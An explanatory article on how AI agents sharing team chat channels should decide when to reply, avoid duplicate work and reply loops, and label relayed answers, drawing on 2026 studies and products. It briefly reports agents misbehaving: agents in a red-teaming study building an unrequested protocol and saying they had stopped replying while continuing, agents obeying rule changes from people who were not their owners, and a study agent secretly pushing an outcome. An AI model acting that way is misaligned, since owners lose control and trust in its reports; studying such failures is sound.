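# Norms for AI agents that share a workspace or chat with people

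## Agents in a shared workspace and the norms they need

Norms for AI agents in shared workspaces are expectations about how they should behave when they work in the same chat channels, documents and code repositories as people and other agents. An agent here is a language model that software runs in a loop with tools, so that it can act as well as reply, for example by searching files, changing code or posting messages. During 2026 several companies brought such agents into ordinary team chat, where a whole group can see and direct them. The norms cover everyday matters, such as who answers a question and who may change a file that someone else is working on.

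Suppose two engineers, Ruth and Imran, share a channel with two agents, one working for each of them. A colleague from support reports that customers are being logged out halfway through paying. Within a minute, both agents answer. Ruth's agent blames login tokens that expire too soon and changes the code to make them last longer. Imran's agent blames a duplicate check on the token and deletes it. Both agents also say that the payment provider shortened its timeout last week, which would matter if true. Ruth asks where that came from. Her agent got it from Imran's agent's message, and Imran's agent got it from a note it had saved some days earlier, which gives no source.

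Ruth and Imran are the agents' principals. A principal is a person or organisation whose instructions an agent should follow. Each fix arrives as a pull request, a proposed change to shared code that can be reviewed before it is merged. The two pull requests change the same lines, so merging one causes a merge conflict in the other, which means version-control software cannot combine the edits by itself.

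The two agents may well be instances, or running copies, of the same model. Instances of a model share their training but know different things because each has its own context, which is everything it can read when it acts, including its instructions, the messages and the files. A session is one continuous piece of work by an instance, such as the work in a single chat thread. An agent carries information into later sessions through memory, the notes it saves outside its context and loads again afterwards. The claim about the payment provider was carried over in such a note. It may have begun as a guess, but the note included only the conclusion.

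*MPAC* (Qian, Fang and Li, 2026) proposes a protocol for coordinating different people's agents, and its leading example is close to this one. Alice's security agent patches a token-expiry bug in two files. Bob's code-quality agent reorganises the login code in the same two files and a third. Neither agent reports to the other, and neither engineer has authority over the other's agent. The edits may cause a visible merge conflict, or one agent may silently overwrite the other's work. In what Qian and colleagues consider the worst case, the edits merge into code that looks plausible but is inconsistent.

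### Three arrangements

One agent can serve a whole channel, several agents can work under a coordinator that assigns tasks and collects results, or each agent can serve a different person, as Ruth's and Imran's do. The difference that matters for norms is where conflicting requests end up.

When everyone shares one agent, conflicting requests reach it in the same context. If Ruth wants longer-lived tokens and Imran wants shorter-lived ones, the agent can see both requests and point out that they are incompatible. Sharing an agent also creates difficulties. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) stress-tests models by giving each user a private session with a shared agent, which has to coordinate the users without breaching anyone's privacy or permissions.

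Agents that work under a coordinator refer their conflicts to it. Agent-to-Agent (A2A), a common protocol for delegating work between agents, assumes an orchestrator that decides who does what and settles anything ambiguous. Models already handle this arrangement fairly well. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools with defined inputs and outputs. They struggle when they have to deal with one another as long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy.

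When each person has a separate agent, the agents are peers of that sort. Qian and colleagues point out that when Alice's agent and Bob's agent disagree, nobody can impose a decision. The principals can reach an agreement, apply an arbitration policy they accepted beforehand, or go to an arbiter whom both recognise. Neither agent can assume that the other follows the same safety policies or reports its own actions correctly. All of this depends on the participants having norms, or shared expectations about how to behave, before a clash occurs. A team with one agent can manage with fewer norms, because whoever runs the agent can correct it. Without norms, Ruth and Imran have little choice but to sort out every collision themselves.

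Experiments have found a large difference. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent serving every user with teams in which each user had an agent, over 77 scenarios and up to five models. (The paper calls the single agent a "coordinator", though it does all the work itself.) It used tasks that current models can handle individually, so that any gap would reflect coordination. In one environment, researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, teams whose agents could message each other achieved 30% of the best possible value, and the single agent achieved 64%. With Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 12% and 32%. In another environment, four people each wanted a fix merged before a release freeze. With Opus 5, the teams delivered 81% of the achievable value and the single agent delivered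 92%. With Sonnet 5, the figures were 78% and 93%.

The gap between teams and a single agent varies with the model and with how the facts arrive. In a third environment, patients' agents competed for appointments at a fully booked clinic. When each patient gave all the relevant facts in one call, teams running OpenAI's GPT-5.6-terra did about as well as the single agent, 89.6% against 89.9%. When the same kind of facts arrived over several calls, the teams scored 44.9% and the single agent 70.2%. Scattered information cannot be the whole explanation, because Opus 5 teams trailed by about twelve points even when all the facts came in one call.

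People often can't share a single agent. Lawyers on two sides of a contract will not give their instructions to the same agent, and an engineer who runs a coding agent on a laptop has no reason to ask who else is running one. Paliskara and colleagues note that systems of separate agents arise on their own, and that nobody can count on them having a team lead or written guidance.

### The deployments

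Anthropic launched Claude Tag on 23 June 2026, putting its model Claude in the workplace chat service Slack. One Claude serves a whole channel, and anyone there can tag it with a task, although each thread runs as a separate session. *Introducing Claude Tag* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that an internal version creates 65% of the Anthropic product team's code.

Claude Tag can also end up working as one agent per person. In a direct message, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Tag works*, it uses the person's own connected accounts and the work counts as that person's. Two engineers who each message it privately about the same repository are therefore in the same position as Ruth and Imran at the start. The reference notes *Claude Tag* record that since September 2026 personal connections also work for requests their owner makes in a channel, which makes the boundary between direct messages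 and channels less clear.

Salesforce's Slack launched Slack Code on 20 August 2026. When someone tags a coding agent in a conversation, the agent opens a dedicated channel where everyone can follow the plan, the code changes and a live preview, according to *Slack Code puts Claude and ChatGPT in the same channel* (Constantin, 2026). *Slack Code* (Hernandez, 2026) reported that by 26 August the product worked with Claude, Cognition's Devin, GitHub Copilot and Vercel's agent, with ChatGPT to follow. According to Slack's help page, a person who starts a code channel from the menu picks one agent for it, so agents from rival companies seem more likely to meet in the project channels where bug reports are posted.

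*Slack wants to drag AI coding out of the terminal* (Nuñez, 2026) describes one such report in the launch demonstration. Someone mentioned a broken feature in an engineering channel, and Devin replied in the thread, investigated, opened a pull request and tagged the engineer who owned the code. The setup is like Ruth and Imran's channel, but with one fewer agent. Jeff Wang of Cognition said that a person still approves every merge, but he suspects merges will be automatic within a year.

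AI Digest, a group that tracks AI capabilities, has run an open-ended experiment called the AI Village since April 2025. It began with four agents working two hours a day. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* counts 27 agents working eight hours a day, each with its own computer and access to a shared group chat. Binksmith's *How the AI Village works* explains that the organisers set a goal, such as raising money for charity, and then mostly leave the agents alone, though the agents need approval before they contact people outside.

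None of these is a clear case of one agent per person. The accounts of Claude Tag and Slack Code come largely from companies with a product to sell. The Village agents take their goals from a single organisation, and few people have taken part in the chat since AI Digest closed it to viewers after August 2025. Kozobarich compares the Village to a field site, which seems right because observing it shows what agents do over weeks but cannot isolate causes. Experiments such as those of Paliskara and colleagues can isolate causes, but they don't show what agents do over weeks, and they simulate the people. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026) reports in its literature review that there is still little research on agents in group settings.

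### How agents differ from human colleagues

Computer-supported cooperative work (CSCW), a much older field, studies how people coordinate through shared tools such as chat, documents and version control. Two of its concepts are also useful for agents. Common ground is what the participants know and know that the others know. Workspace awareness is up-to-date knowledge of what others are doing in a shared workspace. Ruth's and Imran's agents lacked both, since neither knew the other was already working on the file.

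But CSCW findings about people do not automatically apply to agents, because some of them depend on facts about people. Anyone with access can start another copy of an agent, which is impossible with a person, or give an existing agent a different job. As a result, "ask whoever worked on this" may have several answers or none. Reading also takes agents little effort. Anthropic remarks that human organisations may spend considerable time in meetings before they build anything, whereas passing on context takes an agent about as much effort as acting on it. It is therefore reasonable to expect agents to follow norms that would exhaust a person, such as reading the entire thread before replying. However, people still have to read whatever the agents write, and that takes them more effort.

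Agents also forget things that human colleagues would remember. An engineer who fixed a bug on Monday will remember something about it on Tuesday, but an agent starts a new session with only what a person or program loads into it. Binksmith mentions that a Village agent sometimes forgets it has a Twitter account and never posts there again.

Agents on the same model can also make the same choices. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 30 such agents came online together to build a game, and 18 of them gave their branch, a separate line of work on the code, the same name, "mvp-game-loop". *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) found that, after a shared warning, agents on the main model tested kept avoiding a road even though it was emptier. Of the 240 human participants, 129 averaged less than 60 minutes, while no agent did. Two other model families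 showed the same tendency, though none of their runs met the study's full criterion.

Two AI agents with the same training and much the same context are liable to both answer a message at once, or both hold back. When two people see an unanswered message, one is usually a little quicker, and the other notices and holds back. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more than its test agents did, since they will have different backgrounds and will not all run on one company's model.

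### Three ways to hold a norm

Salesforce promises, in *Agentic coding is now multiplayer*, that agents in Slack "follow the same channel norms as any teammate", but doesn't list those norms. People don't need a list, since they learn a channel's norms by watching others, and they follow them partly because colleagues remember who didn't. Agents have hardly any reputation to protect, so a norm needs other support. Developers can train the norm into the model, someone can write it into the agent's instructions, or software can enforce it.

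Training has the widest reach because a model carries its trained habits into every workspace, including those nobody has prepared. It is also the least dependable approach at present. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) concludes that a model that is safe on its own after alignment training may behave less safely when several copies work as a team, although the study tested only Anthropic's Claude family. Anthropic found that its models understand in the abstract that agreement among sources is not necessarily evidence, but tend not to act on this unless prompted.

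Written norms are stored in a system prompt, in a file that agents load when they start, or in memory. In Claude Tag, anyone in a channel can save a norm by telling Claude to remember it, and Claude then applies it to everyone's threads in that channel. Anthropic's example directs all changes to one repository, never another, and requires an automated code check before any pull request. An agent from another company would need the same rule in a place that it reads. When agents do load the rules, their performance can improve substantially. In the clinic experiment, Paliskara and colleagues told every agent to book urgent patients the same day, to act on information even when it came through another caller, and to finish the booking before ending the call. The success rate for Opus 5 teams rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, compared with 84.3% for the single agent.

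An enforced limit does not depend on the agent's judgement. If an administrator sets up Claude in an engineering channel without access to sales data, the channel does not need a rule about that data. Slack Code likewise has agents prepare high-stakes steps, such as releasing code to customers, for a person to approve.

A group food order shows how the three compare. In the personal-assistant environment that Paliskara and colleagues built, agents shared a cart or a booking, and one user had a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. The request was sent to the agent placing the order in 94–99% of completed team episodes, but it was in that agent's context at checkout in only 47–67%. In the rest, the agent checked out too early. Training alone had not taught the models to wait. House rules against early checkout and against overriding other agents improved the Claude teams'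 results, but the teams still did much worse than the single agent. The researchers then reran failed episodes with software that blocked checkout until the agent had read its pending messages. With this block, 73% of the reruns succeeded for Opus 5 and 62% for Sonnet 5, compared with 46% and 30% without it.

Software of this kind can ensure that a message reaches an agent's context, but not that the agent follows it. Even in the original episodes where the request was in context before checkout, the final order complied with it only 56–68% of the time.

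## When an agent should answer and when it should stay silent

Both agents in Ruth and Imran's channel answered the support colleague, whose message named nobody. People handle such moments by taking turns, under rules that the sociologists Harvey Sacks, Emanuel Schegloff and Gail Jefferson described in 1974. *Proactive Conversational Agents with Inner Thoughts* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) restates them. The current speaker may choose who goes next, for example by asking someone a question by name. If the speaker chooses nobody, anyone may start, and whoever starts first gets the turn. If nobody starts, the speaker may carry on.

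In group chat, people mostly decide for themselves whether to reply. In the chat logs that Liu and colleagues analysed, about 95% of messages were open to everyone and 5% were directed at a particular person. When people talk aloud, the first to start can take the turn because the others hear them and stop. But nobody sees a chat message until its author posts it, so several agents can spend a minute writing the same answer.

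*Beyond What to Say* (Tanaka, Uchiyama and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that play Werewolf, a party game in which villagers try to vote out hidden werewolves. Every agent considered speaking after the same ten seconds of silence, so the researchers added a small random delay to each agent's timing to keep them from all starting at once. Even so, one game log shows two agents posting 0.2 seconds apart, the second without having seen the first's message. A delay of a second or two is too short to keep messages apart when each agent needs a minute to write. It helps more if each agent rereads the channel just before posting and drops its answer if someone else has already given it.

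Agents that reply quickly also make it harder for people to finish what they are saying. People often spread one thought over several messages, and an agent that responds to the first may answer only part of a question.

### Naming one responder

Suppose four agents share a channel, and each independently answers an open question with probability 0.3. (Tanaka and colleagues used this probability for the simple agents in their comparison.) The chance that nobody answers is 0.7⁴, or 24%. The chance of exactly one answer is 4 × 0.3 × 0.7³, or 41%. The chance of two or more answers is the remaining 35%.

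Changing how often each agent answers barely improves the chance of getting exactly one answer. Four agents that decide independently do best when each has a one in four chance of answering, and even then a question gets exactly one answer only 42% of the time. Agents on the same model may do worse, because they tend to make the same choices. If each agent answered 30% of questions and all four always decided alike, the channel would get four answers to those questions and none to the rest.

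A team can avoid duplicate answers by naming a default responder, one agent that takes the open questions while the others leave them alone. If that agent answers 95% of them, 5% go unanswered. The team can reduce that share by naming a second agent to step in after a fixed wait. If the second agent is as reliable as the first and fails independently, only one question in 400 goes unanswered. Naming a responder also counters diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to act less when others could also act. The drawback is that another agent may know something the responder does not, so the rule should let that agent add it after the responder has answered.

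Every, a media and software company, tried a shared channel without such a rule. Every's *Five AI Agents Walk Into a Group Chat* describes the channel, which is on the chat service Discord and, unlike the commercial deployments, has one agent for each person. When Brandon Gell asked for rules on how the agents should behave in different channels, two agents, Margot and Zosia, each soon wrote a complete specification, unaware of the other's. Another time, Dan Shipper asked one agent to set a reminder, and two agents set it.

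Even naming an agent did not always stop others from answering. Gell addressed a message to Zosia, and Margot replied. When someone tags an agent on Discord, the other agents see only a numeric ID, so Margot could not tell that the message was for Zosia. Every fixed this with code that turns the tag into a readable name. In another case, Gell told all the agents to update their operating rules, and his colleagues' agents complied before he realised that he should not be changing their rules. The agents then drafted a procedure under which each asks its own person before adopting a new rule.

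The company Every reports that all its failures so far came from agents doing too much. This is one company's account, without counts, and it probably understates how often agents stay silent when they should answer, because a missing remark is harder to notice than a duplicate specification. Every's agents had also begun to divide questions by subject without being told to. When someone asked the group about coding setups, an agent called Montaigne replied that it was a data and analytics bot. A team could make that division explicit by naming a responder for each subject.

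### How Claude Tag decides

Claude Tag mostly avoids the duplicate problem because it puts one Claude in a channel, but it still has to decide whether to answer people who have not tagged it. Until August 2026, a small classifier made a single yes-or-no decision about each new message, based on that message alone.

Anthropic's *Claude Tag now reads even more of the room* (2026) illustrates the weakness of this method with two engineers, Priya and Devon, who are working on the same bug. Priya posts a theory, and Devon posts evidence that bears on it. Neither asks for help or has a free hour to investigate. The classifier does nothing about either message. Each decision is right for the message taken alone, but the classifier misses a piece of work that is obvious when the two messages are read together.

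On 13 August Anthropic announced that it had removed the classifier. Claude now considers messages from across the channel, along with its memory and any standing instructions, and makes one of four moves:

- It replies directly if the answer is short, verifiable and new to the channel.
- It starts longer work in a thread.
- It passes the message to work it already has under way.
- It says nothing.

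For Priya and Devon, Claude opens a thread with an investigation already running and brings in both engineers, although nobody tagged it.

Anthropic puts the improvement at "roughly 30%" but does not say what it measured. The figure could refer to fewer unwanted replies, more useful ones, or a higher score on the company's own rubric. That rubric grades Claude's choices on factors such as how useful the comment is, how confident Claude is in it, and whether a person is better suited to respond. The announcement does not cover cases where another agent is better suited.

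The documentation describes more cautious behavior than the announcement. As of 2 December 2026, Anthropic says that Claude usually does nothing about an untagged message. It may reply briefly when it already has the answer from the channel's history or its memory, pass new details to existing work, or offer to take a concrete next step. It starts a working session only if someone in the channel has told it to pick up that kind of work. Under this rule, Priya and Devon would get an offer at most, unless somebody had already asked Claude to investigate bugs.

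Anthropic does not explain the difference. It may have tightened the rule, or the August example may have left out a standing instruction. Either way, the documented rule is the better norm for a channel with several agents. An unwanted one-line offer takes a few seconds to read, while an unwanted investigation uses computing budget and may repeat another agent's work.

Claude can also stop following a channel. In the July version of the documentation, Claude turned off its own unprompted replies where it found no questions to answer or tasks to pick up. According to the August announcement, it goes to sleep after repeatedly concluding that it has nothing to add. Under the December documentation, Claude stops reading a channel when enough messages have gone by since it last posted, though Anthropic does not give the number. It also stops when it has neither posted nor been mentioned for more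 than ten days. Channels attached to on-call duty are exempt.

Claude posts no notice when it stops reading a channel, though a mention starts it reading again. In a busy channel where people rarely need Claude, its unprompted replies are therefore likely to stop without anyone noticing. People who get no answer cannot tell whether Claude had nothing to add or never read the question. A team that relies on unprompted answers should check now and then that Claude is still reading.

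### How well models judge the moment

Anthropic's 30% combines two kinds of error that a team would want to know separately. *When2Speak* (Nama, Mendi and colleagues, 2026) defines a rate for each. The false interruption rate, FP / (FP + TN), is how often the agent speaks when it should stay silent. The missed intervention rate, FN / (FN + TP), is how often it stays silent when it should speak. Here FP is the number of wrong messages, TN correct silences, FN wrong silences and TP correct messages.

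The researchers had language models write 16,000 group conversations, each with two to six human characters and an AI agent. The conversations contain about 217,000 decisions about whether the agent should speak, and in about 14% of them it should. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta. Its last three columns apply the error rates to 1,000 turns, of which 137 call for a message.

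| Llama-3.1-8B | False interruption rate | Missed intervention rate | Warranted messages | Unwarranted messages | Missed chances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 73.1% | 12.8% | 119 | 631 | 18 |
| After training on examples | 4.4% | 52.1% | 66 | 38 | 71 |
| After further reinforcement learning | 22.7% | 18.6% | 112 | 196 | 25 |

Training on examples stopped the model from talking constantly but made it stay silent on half the turns when it should have spoken. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded good decisions and penalised needless interruptions, corrected most of those misses. This version still interrupted on 22.7% of the turns that called for silence, and such turns are so common that nearly two thirds of its messages would be unwarranted. This may be partly because Nama and colleagues trained it on equal numbers of speaking and silent turns. They balanced the turns because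 the model otherwise learned never to speak.

Model size made little difference. On a combined score for both decisions, a trained model almost nine times larger reached 0.747, against 0.740 for the small one. That suggests developers can train an agent's timing. But the conversations, including when the agent was supposed to speak, were generated by a language model. The scores measure agreement with that timing, and people in a real channel might prefer something different.

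In *When Should AI Chime In?*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked people when an AI should post in a group conversation. The 89 participants held 35 typed conversations in groups of two to four, either planning trips and events or discussing research. They then wrote 384 factual messages that could have helped their group. For each message, group members marked the ideal moment to post it and the range of acceptable moments, or said that it should not appear at all. The researchers then gave the messages to 15 models, which went through each conversation turn by turn and decided whether to post. A model could not reverse a decision to post.

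When deciding turn by turn, the models placed only 19.0% of messages at a moment that at least one participant considered ideal. Their usual mistake was speaking too early, with 46.4% of messages placed before any participant's acceptable range began and 1.0% after every range had ended. People from outside the groups, who also decided turn by turn, did slightly better, placing 23.7% of messages at an ideal moment and 39.7% too early. When the models could read the whole conversation first, they placed 57.8% at an ideal moment.

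Models speak too early partly because they must decide again at every turn whether to speak. If the right moment comes after twenty turns, a model with a 3% chance of wrongly deciding to speak at each turn will speak too early 46% of the time. An agent in a real channel has the same problem, because every new message is another chance to speak too soon.

The models' written reasoning suggests a second cause. When they decided to post, 92.8% of their justifications argued only that the message fitted the current point in the conversation, and only 0.14% considered whether a later moment might be better. Instructing the models to consider waiting might help, but Wang and colleagues did not test this. Their study also provides little evidence about when to stay silent, because participants rejected only 44 of the 1,091 placements they judged. No agent could always choose a moment that everyone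 considered ideal, because all the members of a group named the same ideal moment for only 30% of messages, although their acceptable ranges overlapped for 77%.

*Jarvis* (2026) describes a speech agent that follows a group's discussion of a shared document and speaks only when the group misses or misstates a fact. It first waits to give people a chance to correct the mistake themselves, and it backs each claim with a source they can check on screen.

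Liu and colleagues began by having 24 participants chat on Slack in groups of three, then go back through the messages and explain why they had spoken or held back. Relevance was the most common consideration, with 77 mentions. Filling a gap in what the group knew and keeping a fair balance between speakers had 33 mentions each.

Their system, Inner Thoughts, turns such reasons into a score. When a message arrives or ten seconds pass in silence, the agent drafts several possible contributions. A language model lists reasons for and against each one and rates it from 1 to 5. If anyone may speak, the agent posts its highest-rated contribution when the rating reaches a threshold. It uses a separate threshold for interrupting someone else's turn, and it always answers on its own turn. Ten evaluators compared conversations among agents using this method with conversations in which a model predicted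 the next speaker. They preferred Inner Thoughts 82% of the time.

In a further test, 12 people in six pairs chatted with three versions of the agent. Seven people rated the most selective version last, and two rated it first. Six preferred the moderately active version, and four preferred the one that talked constantly. This is weak evidence against restraint at work, because the topics were hobbies, travel and weekends. A silent companion is dull in a ten-minute social chat, but colleagues in a work channel usually have other things to do. The agent's scoring also makes it more likely to speak the longer it has been quiet, which suits social chat better than work.

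Tanaka and colleagues adapted the method to Werewolf and found no significant improvement over simpler agents. Four of their ten evaluators preferred the simpler agents, three preferred the adapted ones and three had no preference. The most common complaint about the adapted agents was that they failed to answer direct questions. This was probably because they made five calls to a language model each time they considered speaking, while the simpler agents made two. An agent should therefore skip most of this deliberation when someone addresses it by name.

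### How prominent the agent should be

People also change their behaviour when an agent is present. In *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her*, Johnson, Huang and colleagues (2026) had 18 pairs hold three video discussions with a voice agent called Lisa. The researchers secretly gave Lisa an outcome to argue for. In one discussion, Lisa sat at the virtual table and could speak during pauses. In another, it waited at the edge of the screen and could raise a hand, but could not speak until invited in. In a third, each person could consult it only in a private room.

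Participants treated Lisa much like a coworker when it was at the table. They invited it to speak during lulls and hesitated to interrupt it, partly because their partner was watching. These courtesies gave Lisa more chances to push its own preference. Most participants liked the version at the edge of the screen best overall, but few fully used the control it gave them. Many invited Lisa in early because they were curious about its raised hand, and most pairs then left it at the table until the end. One participant said that "sending her out didn't really feel worth it".

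If people are that reluctant to dismiss an agent in a group, the default setting matters more than whether they can turn it off. Claude Tag allows unprompted replies by default. Unless an administrator has locked the setting, any channel member can limit Claude to replying when mentioned, but they have to make that choice for everyone in the channel.

The private rooms avoided interruptions but had drawbacks. Participants brought back the points that helped their own side, and some asked Lisa how to defeat their partner's argument. Participants with strong assigned preferences also reported watching less closely for errors than they did when Lisa waited at the edge. The study involved only pairs, who talked for about 15 minutes at a time. Since each version changed both Lisa's position and the participants' control over it, Johnson and colleagues cannot say which change produced the effects.

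### Quieter ways to respond

A message takes up its readers' time whether or not it helps. Suppose a useful answer saves someone ten minutes, and each person spends 15 seconds reading any message. Posting in a channel of 20 people then takes five minutes of the group's time, so it is worthwhile only if the answer is more likely than not to be useful. In a thread that four people read, posting takes one minute, and a one-in-ten chance is enough. By this estimate, the *When2Speak* model could post to the whole channel after training on examples, when 63% of its messages were warranted, but should keep to threads after reinforcement learning, when 36% were.

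Microsoft's *Building Agents for Teams* (2026) recommends several ways to reduce this burden in Teams, its workplace chat service. An agent can react to a request with an eyes emoji to show that it has started, then replace the emoji with a tick when it finishes. It can put long findings in a thread. If the work takes hours, the agent can quote the original request in its answer so that people know what it is replying to.

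Claude Tag uses a similar signal. According to Anthropic, Claude reacts with an emoji within seconds when someone mentions it in a channel. If Claude starts a working session, the thread also shows an indicator with a Stop button. This prevents a common kind of duplicate work, where a person hears nothing for a minute and asks someone else.

An agent could also use an emoji reaction to show other agents that it has taken a task. At Every, a reaction from Margot might have stopped Zosia from writing a second specification. This only works if the software loads reactions into each agent's context and each agent checks for them before it starts. The agents also need a rule for ties, such as giving the task to the agent that reacted first, because two agents may react at almost the same moment.

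Private suggestions interrupt only one person. *Can You Say This for Me?* (2026) cites earlier research in which private prompts from an agent were more effective and better received than public ones. In Claude Tag, a private suggestion is a card that offers to do something for one person and expires after a day. If the person accepts, Claude quotes the suggestion in a message in the thread and does the work there. Colleagues can therefore check the result, whereas they could not check the advice from Lisa's private rooms.

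### Mention-only or unprompted

Under the strictest norm, an agent answers only when someone mentions it. People then decide who speaks next, and the agent doesn't have to guess whether a message to everyone calls for a reply. Models have been bad at guessing this. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to predict the next speaker in human chat logs, it was right 69.7% of the time after a message to a particular person, but only 12.1% of the time, no better than chance, after a message to everyone.

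The drawback of a mention-only agent is that people have to realise it could help and remember to ask. Priya and Devon did not ask, so a mention-only agent would not have helped with their bug. Nobody knows how common such cases are. In *When2Speak*, 86% of warranted messages come without anyone addressing the agent, but that figure is weak evidence about real teams because Nama and colleagues instructed the model that wrote the conversations to avoid direct address where possible.

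A mention-only agent also stays silent when a colleague is about to act on a false statement. Suppose Ruth is about to merge a fix that depends on the supposed timeout change, and an agent has the payment provider's notice showing that the timeout hasn't changed. The agent should speak before the merge, without waiting for a mention, and link to the notice. When no one is about to act on a false statement, the agent can wait, as *Jarvis* does, and let people correct the mistake themselves.

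In a channel with several agents, the evidence favours having agents respond only when mentioned by default, with a few exceptions that the team chooses. One agent can answer open questions on subjects the team has listed. Any agent can correct a factual error that is about to cause harm. Agents can offer to do other work but should not begin until someone accepts. Claude Tag already supports the first exception. For example, a saved instruction can have Claude answer questions about the deploy process without being tagged. Teams can also give an agent a wider role in a channel meant for requests, as Anthropic's *Triage requests* describes. In that role, Claude still waits for a tag, then answers what it can, flags duplicates and directs the rest to the right people.

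In Ruth and Imran's channel, only the agent responsible for login problems would have answered the support colleague. It would have reacted to the message, looked into the fault and offered a fix in the thread. The other agent would have stayed silent unless it had something to add. This works only if both agents have the rule.

None of these studies compared agents that reply only when mentioned with agents that also reply unprompted in a working team over several weeks. A team can make a rough comparison itself by starting with mentions alone, then allowing one kind of unprompted reply at a time and withdrawing permission for any kind that people ignore. Claude Tag partly automates this, since Anthropic has Claude record whether people act on its unprompted replies and speak less in channels where they don't.

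## Answering other agents and answering in their place

Agents in a shared channel can read and answer one another's messages as well as people's. Suppose "The login tests passed" appears in Ruth and Imran's channel. An agent could have posted this message in any of four situations, and without a label it would mislead readers in a different way in each.

| What the agent is doing | Example | What readers will wrongly infer |
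|---|---|---|
| Replying to another agent | Ruth's agent asked, and Imran's agent answers | A person asked and is dealing with the matter |
| Relaying another agent's answer | Ruth's agent repeats what Imran's agent told it | Ruth's agent looked at the test results itself |
| Answering in another agent's place | Someone asked Imran's agent, and Ruth's agent answers | Imran's agent has seen the question and agrees with the answer |
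| Posting under a person's name | Imran's agent posts from Imran's account | Imran has read the results and will stand by them |

A few extra words prevent each mistake. If Ruth's agent writes "Imran's agent reports that the login tests passed; I haven't looked at the results", nobody will count its message as a second check.

Agents need these labels as much as people do. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* that an agent that receives a request from another agent tends to assume someone authorised it. Even an accurate relay can cause mistakes if it leaves something out. In their invented example, a contractor asks a company chatbot for a flight to a conference in Sydney, and the chatbot passes the request to a booking agent without saying where the contractor is travelling from. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive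 leaving from head office and books a business-class seat from the wrong airport. Reid and colleagues propose that the chatbot fill in a form, so that an empty field prompts the booking agent to ask. In a chat, an agent can get much the same effect by listing what it doesn't know.

### How reply loops start

Software that runs a chat agent typically gives it a turn when a message arrives, and the agent usually replies. If its reply gives another agent a turn, the two can keep replying to each other until something stops them.

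More agents make this much worse. Suppose every agent answers every message it did not write. With two agents, a person's message gets two replies, each of those gets one more, and the channel receives two new messages per round indefinitely. With four agents, the rounds bring 4, 12, 36 and then 108 messages. In general, if each of n agents answers another agent's message with probability p, each message gets p(n − 1) replies on average, and the exchange dies out by itself if that number is below one. Four agents that each answer 30% of messages are just under the limit, at 0.9. Their exchanges do end, but a single message from a person leads to 12 agent messages on average. (Agents that answer several messages at once would post fewer.)

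Email programs had this problem earlier, when automatic replies set off other automatic replies. In *Recommendations for Automatic Responses to Electronic Mail*, Moore (2004) proposed a standard to prevent it. Every automatic reply should carry a header that marks it as automatic, and automatic responders should not answer messages with that header. An out-of-office notice should go out only if the sender explicitly addressed the absent person, and the same sender should not get it again for several days. Agents in a chat can't adopt all of this, because they sometimes have good reason to answer one another. But their software can at least mark which messages come from agents.

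In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) put six agents on Discord in February 2026, and 20 AI researchers spent two weeks interacting with them and trying to make them fail. The agents ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to chat services, memory files and other tools. Four used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each had an owner, its own virtual machine and an email account. OpenClaw's developers advise against letting several people use one agent in this way. Shapira and colleagues did not try to measure failure rates, so their cases show that a failure can happen but not how often to expect it.

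One agent got into a loop on its own. Its owner told it to check its email and respond when appropriate, and it kept answering the same messages because nobody had told it when to stop. Restricting it to unread messages fixed this.

A researcher deliberately started a longer exchange between two agents, Ash and Flux, neither of which the researcher owned, by telling them to respond to each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question. The agents continued for about an hour before they shut down the scheduled jobs that kept the exchange going. By then they had designed a coordination protocol that nobody had asked for. The instruction made the exchange hard to end because every message had to include a question. Two other agents, Doug and Mira, had a reason to stop because they were working on a specific task, with Doug teaching Mira to download research papers. They worked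 through several failed attempts until a download succeeded.

People can also mistake an ordinary exchange for a loop. Before the deliberate test, the owner of Ash and Flux saw the two agents replying to each other, panicked and took Flux down. A user had in fact been prompting them every few messages. If each agent had named the person whose request it was answering, the owner could have seen that a user was involved.

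### Rules that stop them

The simplest rule is that an agent replies to another agent only when mentioned. This stops most accidental loops, but agents can still loop if they mention whoever they are answering, as people often do out of politeness, because each mention entitles the other agent to reply. An agent should therefore mention another agent only when it needs something from that agent.

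A second safeguard limits how often two bots can message each other. By default, OpenClaw's *Bot loop protection* allows two bots to exchange 20 messages in 60 seconds and then blocks the pair for another 60 seconds. A blocked message gets no reply, so a fast loop should end there unless something restarts it. The limit doesn't stop slower loops. Two agents that each take four seconds to answer post 15 messages a minute, so they could post 900 in an hour without reaching it.

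For groups of agents that respond to the same message, OpenClaw counts rounds instead. The exchange ends after four rounds or 32 turns, or earlier if every agent passes. This kind of limit is better for a work channel because it also stops slow loops. When agents reach the limit, one of them should tell a person what remains unresolved.

Agents should also stop when they have nothing new to add. A result or a necessary question justifies another message, while thanks and agreement can go in an emoji reaction if the software doesn't treat reactions as new messages. But an agent can only stop if its software lets it stay silent. During a dispute with researchers, Ash said more than a dozen times that it was done responding, and then answered the next person who addressed it. Shapira and colleagues point out that even a perfectly calibrated agent would have failed, because Ash had no way to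 opt out of replying.

### Claude Tag's rule for other bots

In Claude Tag, Claude reads messages from other apps and bots as context but replies only if the message includes @Claude, according to Anthropic. This applies to alerts, automated workflows and other companies' agents.

Suppose a monitoring bot posts that payment errors have doubled. Claude reads the alert and does nothing. If Ruth replies to the alert with "@Claude triage this", Claude investigates. If the team wants Claude to investigate every such alert, it can include "@Claude" in the alert's text. Similarly, Claude answers Devin only if Devin mentions Claude.

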